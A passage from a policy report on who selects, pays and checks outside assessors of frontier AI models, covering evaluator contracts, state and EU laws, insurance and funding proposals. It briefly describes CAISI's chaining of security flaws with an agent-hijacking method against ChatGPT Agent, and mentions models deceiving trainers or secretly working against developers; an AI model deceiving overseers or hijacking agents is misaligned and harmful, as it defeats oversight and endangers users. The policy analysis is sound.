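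A rule that lets developers remove confidential evidence but not unfavourable evidence may be hard to enforce. A transcript in which a model deceives its trainers could both embarrass OpenAI and reveal how it trains models. OpenAI would then have a legitimate reason and a self-interested reason to remove it, and Apollo would have trouble proving which one led to the removal. Redaction could also protect an evaluator. If Apollo exaggerated a danger, readers who couldn't see the transcript would be less likely to notice.

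Apollo's team faces a stricter rule for anything it learns by talking to employees. It can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in May. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitor's records. Otherwise it would need OpenAI's formal confirmation. If OpenAI declined to give it, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule also protects OpenAI from rumours, since the engineer may be wrong.

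### When the two sides disagree

The 2025 excerpts contain no procedure for challenging a refusal to approve publication, though the full contracts may have one. If they don't, an evaluator whose report OpenAI rejected would have to accept the decision or break its contract. One excerpt allows disclosures required by a law or court order, so a regulator with the power to demand documents could obtain an unpublished report.

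Apollo's main protection is that it can speak publicly. OpenAI has let it explain the terms and limits of its work, which the 2025 excerpts treated as confidential. If OpenAI withheld important data, Apollo could report which questions it couldn't assess. That threat may be strong at the moment because OpenAI faces California's lawsuit, has promised independent assessments under the accord it signed at the White House in September, and would look bad if a well-known evaluator complained or quit. NPR reported that the whole field has a few dozen organisations, so OpenAI couldn't easily replace Apollo with an equally reputable evaluator.

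The threat will be weaker once public attention fades, and OpenAI could wait for an agreement to expire without breaking it. Apollo's assignment also has two stages, so if it publishes a harsh report after the first, it will still need OpenAI's cooperation for the second.

Developers and evaluators can also come into conflict after an assessment ends, when staff change jobs. Reuters reported that AI companies fear evaluators could take their secrets to rivals. A cooling-off period, during which an evaluator may not work for any developer, would reduce that danger and the temptation to be lenient toward a possible future employer. But a long, unpaid period might deter skilled people from becoming evaluators, and the field is already short of them.

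### Disclosing the conditions of a test

SecureBio reported its shortened test of Astra under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations. Evaluators who adopt it answer a list of questions about their conflicts of interest and the conditions in which they worked. NPR reported that several organisations have adopted the standard.

Some of these answers are easier for readers to use than a general statement of interest. Readers who know that SecureBio had four days, for instance, can compare that with the 20 days an independent evaluation often needs. Other evaluators seem to be similarly rushed. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

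Under AEF-1, an evaluator can disclose bad conditions but may be unable to change them. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. If every evaluator refused to test a model in fewer than 20 days, a developer would have to allow the time or release the model without an outside test, but if one evaluator accepted five days, the developer could hire that one. Disclosure would still help, because customers and legislators could see which reports came from rushed tests.

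### Tests by rivals and governments

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic simulated high-stakes situations, often in long conversations, to look for behaviour that ordinary tests would miss. It argued that no single team could think of every useful scenario. According to VentureBeat, the results included a finding that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than one of Anthropic's own Claude models, meaning it behaved more as its developers intended. This finding is more credible because Anthropic had no commercial reason to publish it.

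A rival developer has the skill and computing power to test a company's models, doesn't need its fees, and gains from finding faults. But when two companies test each other, each can hurt the other. Suppose a company gains 4 points by publishing a damaging result and the other loses 10. In a single exchange, each gains by publishing, whatever the other does, so both publish and end up 6 points worse off. If they expect to test each other every year, both do better by quietly agreeing to leave out the worst findings. Nothing indicates that Anthropic and OpenAI did this, but they would have a reason to if the exchange became regular. Neither is likely to show a competitor the code and training data that it might show METR.

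Government institutes have no fees or sales to protect. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes what the American institute, CAISI, found under a voluntary agreement. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf, and attacked the released version in July 2025. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, and after further work combined them with a method of taking control of an AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites.

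CAISI's persistence suggests that outsiders can test seriously under a voluntary agreement. But OpenAI had a strong interest in learning about these flaws, because criminals could have used them against its customers. A developer has less reason to welcome a finding that it should delay a profitable model for months. In April 2026, Hashim argued in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that no developer, including OpenAI, should decide whether a model is safe to release. Developers still make that decision under a voluntary agreement. An institute that finds a serious danger can warn the developer and its own government. Unless a law gives it more power, however, it can't stop the release, and it depends on the developer's goodwill to see the next model early.

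## Laws and proposals on who appoints and pays the assessor

A law can require a developer to admit an assessor, but the assessor may still need to please the developer. How much a rule changes this depends on who selects the assessor, who pays, who checks the work, who may publish it, and what happens after a bad result.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The bill, SB 315, passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

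The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some AI developers to hire an auditor every year, with audits beginning in 2028. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The developer may not make the fee depend on the audit's result, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

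The auditor can still fear losing next year's contract, as under OpenAI's similar rule on payment. The act doesn't limit how many years the same auditor may serve or stop a developer from sounding out several firms before hiring one. It also doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would surely count, but it is less clear whether Accenture's business of promoting Anthropic's tools would.

The act does not provide for anyone to recheck the auditor's work, and the state receives only a redacted copy of the audit report. The report must name the staff involved, their conflicts of interest and the methods they used, and the lead auditor must sign it. These details would help an investigator later.

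The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each removal as far as those concerns allow. This is a clear improvement on OpenAI's 2025 contracts, which let the company withhold approval for a whole report. However, the developer makes the redactions itself, and the auditor has no stated right to object to them in public.

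The larger weakness is that the audit covers only whether the developer obeyed the act's rules on safety frameworks, including whether it followed its own framework. A developer that promises little can pass easily with a dangerous model. If the auditor finds a breach, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its October 2026 rate, Anthropic earns $3 million in about 20 minutes. A published breach could do more damage than the fine, especially to a company with public shareholders, but a failed audit doesn't require anyone to delay a model.

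### California and New York

California regulates auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. *AB 1405* (2026), as published by CalMatters, creates a public registry of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. They may not audit systems they helped build, and individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule.

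Under AB 1405, an auditor must tell the client about gaps in the evidence, but the client doesn't have to publish the report. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can investigate and remove the auditor from the registry. That gives California a check on assessors that Illinois lacks, though it depends on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. The law may also not cover much of the work that matters most here, such as testing whether a model helps with pathogens, because such a test isn't obviously an audit of internal controls.

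The other law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". These organizations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit that met the state's standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

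SB 813 originally offered developers much larger rewards for certification. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes a version that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified models. A later draft would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Without those rewards, developers have less reason to volunteer for an audit or to look for a lenient one. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

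New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and has no audit requirement like the one in Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 as laws that generally have developers assess and disclose their own risks. Illinois otherwise followed these two laws closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so New York could add an audit requirement without redesigning its act.

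### European and federal rules

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models promise that qualified outside evaluators, whom they choose themselves, will test for each systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect society as a whole. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must count the missing test as extra uncertainty about the risk.

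The AI Act itself gives the European Commission stronger powers. The Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do it, so the developer doesn't choose the evaluator. It can also restrict or withdraw a model and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, which is about $2.4 billion for a company with a turnover of $81 billion. The Commission can use these powers effectively only if it has enough specialists.

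American federal policy relies on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

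The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would go further. According to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026), it would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. On 30 November, Amodei was still asking for a law that would mandate testing, which suggests that Congress hadn't passed the bill by then.

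| | Who selects | Who pays | Who checks the assessor | Who may publish | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Developer | Developer | Nobody routinely | Developer must, with redactions | A fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | A state agency, mainly after complaints | Client decides | Possible evidence in a lawsuit |
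| New York | No outside assessor required | – | – | Developer publishes its own account | Fines for breaking the act |
| EU Code and AI Act | Developer; the Commission for its own evaluations | Developer; public funds for the Commission's | The Commission can run its own evaluation | Mostly the developer, in summary | Possible fines or limits on the model |
| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | Nobody with legal power | No enforceable duty | No legal penalty |
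| FRONTIER Act bill | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Developer | The licensing authority | Verifier reports to federal overseers | Overseers learn of it |

### Licensed private regulators

The FRONTIER Act draws on an older idea, which Hadfield and Clark (2026) set out in *Regulatory Markets*. They propose that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. The government would set the outcome, such as an acceptably low accident rate, and the regulators would compete to find better ways of achieving it. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators can't turn such aims into technical rules quickly enough, and that industry bodies that write the rules themselves don't answer to voters. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to buy these services.

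Weil objects that developers would pick the most lenient regulator, as issuers did with credit-rating agencies before 2008. Supporters reply that the government can revoke the licence of a regulator that passes everyone. Weil answers that a government with enough expertise to do this reliably would need private regulators much less.

Rechecking a sample takes fewer experts than assessing every model, but the government couldn't identify a lenient regulator from its results alone. Suppose three of the ten major models released in a year are over the permitted risk. A strict regulator that catches 90 percent of them would miss 0.3 a year on average, and a lenient one that catches 60 percent would miss 1.2. A difference of about one model a year could easily be due to chance. The government would have to re-examine individual assessments, which takes people as skilled as the regulator's own.

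*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers. Certified developers could not be sued when customers misuse their models. In a later post on Hyperdimensional, *Putting Private Governance Into Action*, Ball explains that a developer could leave at any time and lose only this protection. A developer could therefore respond to a stricter certifier by giving up certification altogether. Weil adds that a developer with this protection has a reason to do whatever earns the certificate but little reason to reduce risk in other ways. Connecticut is trying a milder version, in which up to five approved verifiers can issue certificates that help a company in court without fully protecting it.

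### Insurers as assessors

Weil would make developers carry liability insurance and let the insurer judge the risk. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but the insurer would lose money if it underestimated the risk, whereas an auditor might lose nothing. Suppose a policy covers $10 billion and the true chance of a full claim is 1 percent a year. An insurer that puts the chance at 0.1 percent and charges only for the expected loss collects $10 million a year and pays out $100 million on average.

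Weil supports this with the history of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical products. Fire insurers backed it in 1894 because they had to pay when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but their customers want honest results because they are usually the people a faulty product would hurt, which is often not true of AI developers' customers.

Developers could still shop around for the cheapest policy. If five insurers make honest estimates with random errors, that policy will tend to come from the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers can learn to add a margin for this after a few expensive claims, but in AI they would have few claims to learn from.

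The model works worst for catastrophes. If an event that would cause $10 trillion of damage has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year, the public's expected loss is $10 billion. An insurer with a $10 billion policy has an expected loss of only $10 million, so the premium would hardly reflect the danger. Weil accepts that insurers would have no more at stake in such cases than a paid auditor. He suggests requiring them to disclose their risk assessments, with liability for false ones, and keeping public oversight of the risks that premiums don't cover.

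Weil also proposes that every developer pay a share of the damages from a catastrophe caused by any of them, as American nuclear operators do after an accident. That would give each company a reason to watch its rivals, but it would not raise enough money to cover the damages. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, while Anthropic and OpenAI together were worth less than $3 trillion in November 2026, and much of that value would vanish after a disaster.

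His most useful reply is that many precautions against ordinary losses also reduce the risk of catastrophe. For instance, better containment during tests could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face and would help against a much worse escape. The overlap is weaker for a model that appears to behave well for years while secretly working against its developer, because insurers would see no claims until it was too late.

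### Stricter rules for auditors

Another approach keeps paid auditors but tightens the rules they work under. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions about safety. They define four levels of assurance. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the leading developers reach the second level soon, and concede that nobody can yet reach the third or fourth.

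Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose financial relationships, and they propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Standard terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. A separate body would hold auditors to government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation. It would be much like the body that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal.

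Developers can object that deep access puts both trade secrets and safety at risk. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, could run it without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. Only part of an audit team might see the most secret material, and only on the developer's premises. Illinois already lets developers require on-site review and restrict note-taking and copying. These measures address most of the concern, but a developer could use them to slow an unwelcome audit. Someone else should therefore be able to overrule restrictions that security doesn't justify.

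The paper leaves open who should pay, but calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Several of its writers belong to METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could win contracts if audits became compulsory. Others come from an insurance business and Fathom. Weil and Ball, who disagree about private verifiers, are also listed. The paper says that not everyone listed endorses every claim.

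### A levy and random assignment

Koivula and Tlaie, who warned that small evaluators can come to depend on one developer's contracts, propose paying assessors from a pooled fund instead. If developers paid into the pool but still picked the assessor, assessors known to be lenient would keep getting work. The pool helps most when someone other than the developers appoints the assessor.

A hypothetical law imposing a 0.1 percent levy on the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI would raise $121 million a year, based on Anthropic's annual revenue rate of $81 billion in October 2026 and OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue of $40 billion. Each company would pay less than nine hours of its revenue.

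| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Illustrative levy | $121 million a year |
| Contributions to METR in 2024 | $13.6 million |
| Commitments to METR over six months, announced in August 2026 | About $71 million |
| Planned spending by Anthropic and Accenture on embedded evaluation | At least $400 million a year on average |

A developer would register each major model before release. The fund would remove assessors with conflicts of interest from its list and choose two of the rest at random. Both would get the same flat fee regardless of what they found, and a third team would repeat 20% of the tests on the same version of the model. The fund would publish both reports, with security redactions that it approved. This design follows the Gujarat reform, which made pollution auditors' reports far more truthful.

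If the two companies released ten major models a year, the fund would pay for 20 assessments. With eight approved assessors, each could expect two or three of these a year, however harsh its last report had been. The evaluator in the earlier invented example lost $2.5 million in expected profit by reporting a fault. Under this scheme, it would not lose that money. Even with random assignment, though, it could still hope to work for a developer later.

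The fund would run short of qualified staff before it ran short of money. If each assessment cost $4 million, enough to employ 20 people for six months at the $400,000 a year assumed earlier for METR, the 20 assessments would cost $80 million and need 200 full-time staff. METR has fewer than 50. Most of the other people with the right skills work for developers, and a waiting period would keep them from assessing their former employers immediately. The fund could hire them and pay them during a one-year wait, which for 30 recruits would cost $12 million, a tenth of the levy. Building enough teams would still take years, so the fund might at first cover only each company's most capable model.

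Capture is harder to prevent. An administration friendly to developers could fill the list with lenient assessors, and one that wanted to look tough could fill it with campaigners. The fund would also have its own interests. A delay that cost a developer $1 billion in revenue would cost the fund $1 million, while public alarm could persuade legislators to raise the levy. A law could fix the levy rate for several years, require the criteria for joining the list and every draw to be published, and let assessors appeal in court if the fund removed them. Those rules would make capture easier to see, though a determined government could still change them.

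Illinois will charge large developers their share of what the state spends on administering its audit law, which is a small precedent for funding assessors through a levy. The state could add the assessors' fees to that charge, but it would also have to take the choice of auditor away from developers. A levy alone wouldn't give anyone the power to delay a model after a bad report.

### Testing without permission

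Outsiders can also test released models without being hired, if developers and the law allow it. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop 99 percent of harmful requests. A researcher who sends 500 such requests would expect about five to get through. If 40 do, the claim is very doubtful. But the developer may suspend the researcher's account after the first few dozen requests, or threaten to sue for breaching its terms of use.

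Brundage and colleagues recommend a "safe harbor", a legal protection for people who test in good faith. Because a criminal looking for instructions could claim to be a researcher, they would protect only those who follow established best practices, and would leave no gap in liability for real harm. The protection could also exclude anyone who stole data, disrupted the service or published a working attack before the developer had time to respond.

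Signatories to the EU Code promise to give some outside researchers free access to their most capable models and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing, if the researchers meet certain conditions. A signatory normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The promise covers only researchers who get access under the Code, so a developer might refuse access to someone whose earlier work it dislikes. A law could protect anyone who meets the conditions.

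Illinois protects employees who report dangers but doesn't give outside testers similar protection. If it did, independent researchers could repeat some of the tests in a system card or an auditor's report and publish any large differences in the results, at no cost to the state. They would get access to the model only after its release, so their work could expose a bad assessment but couldn't replace one made before the release decision.
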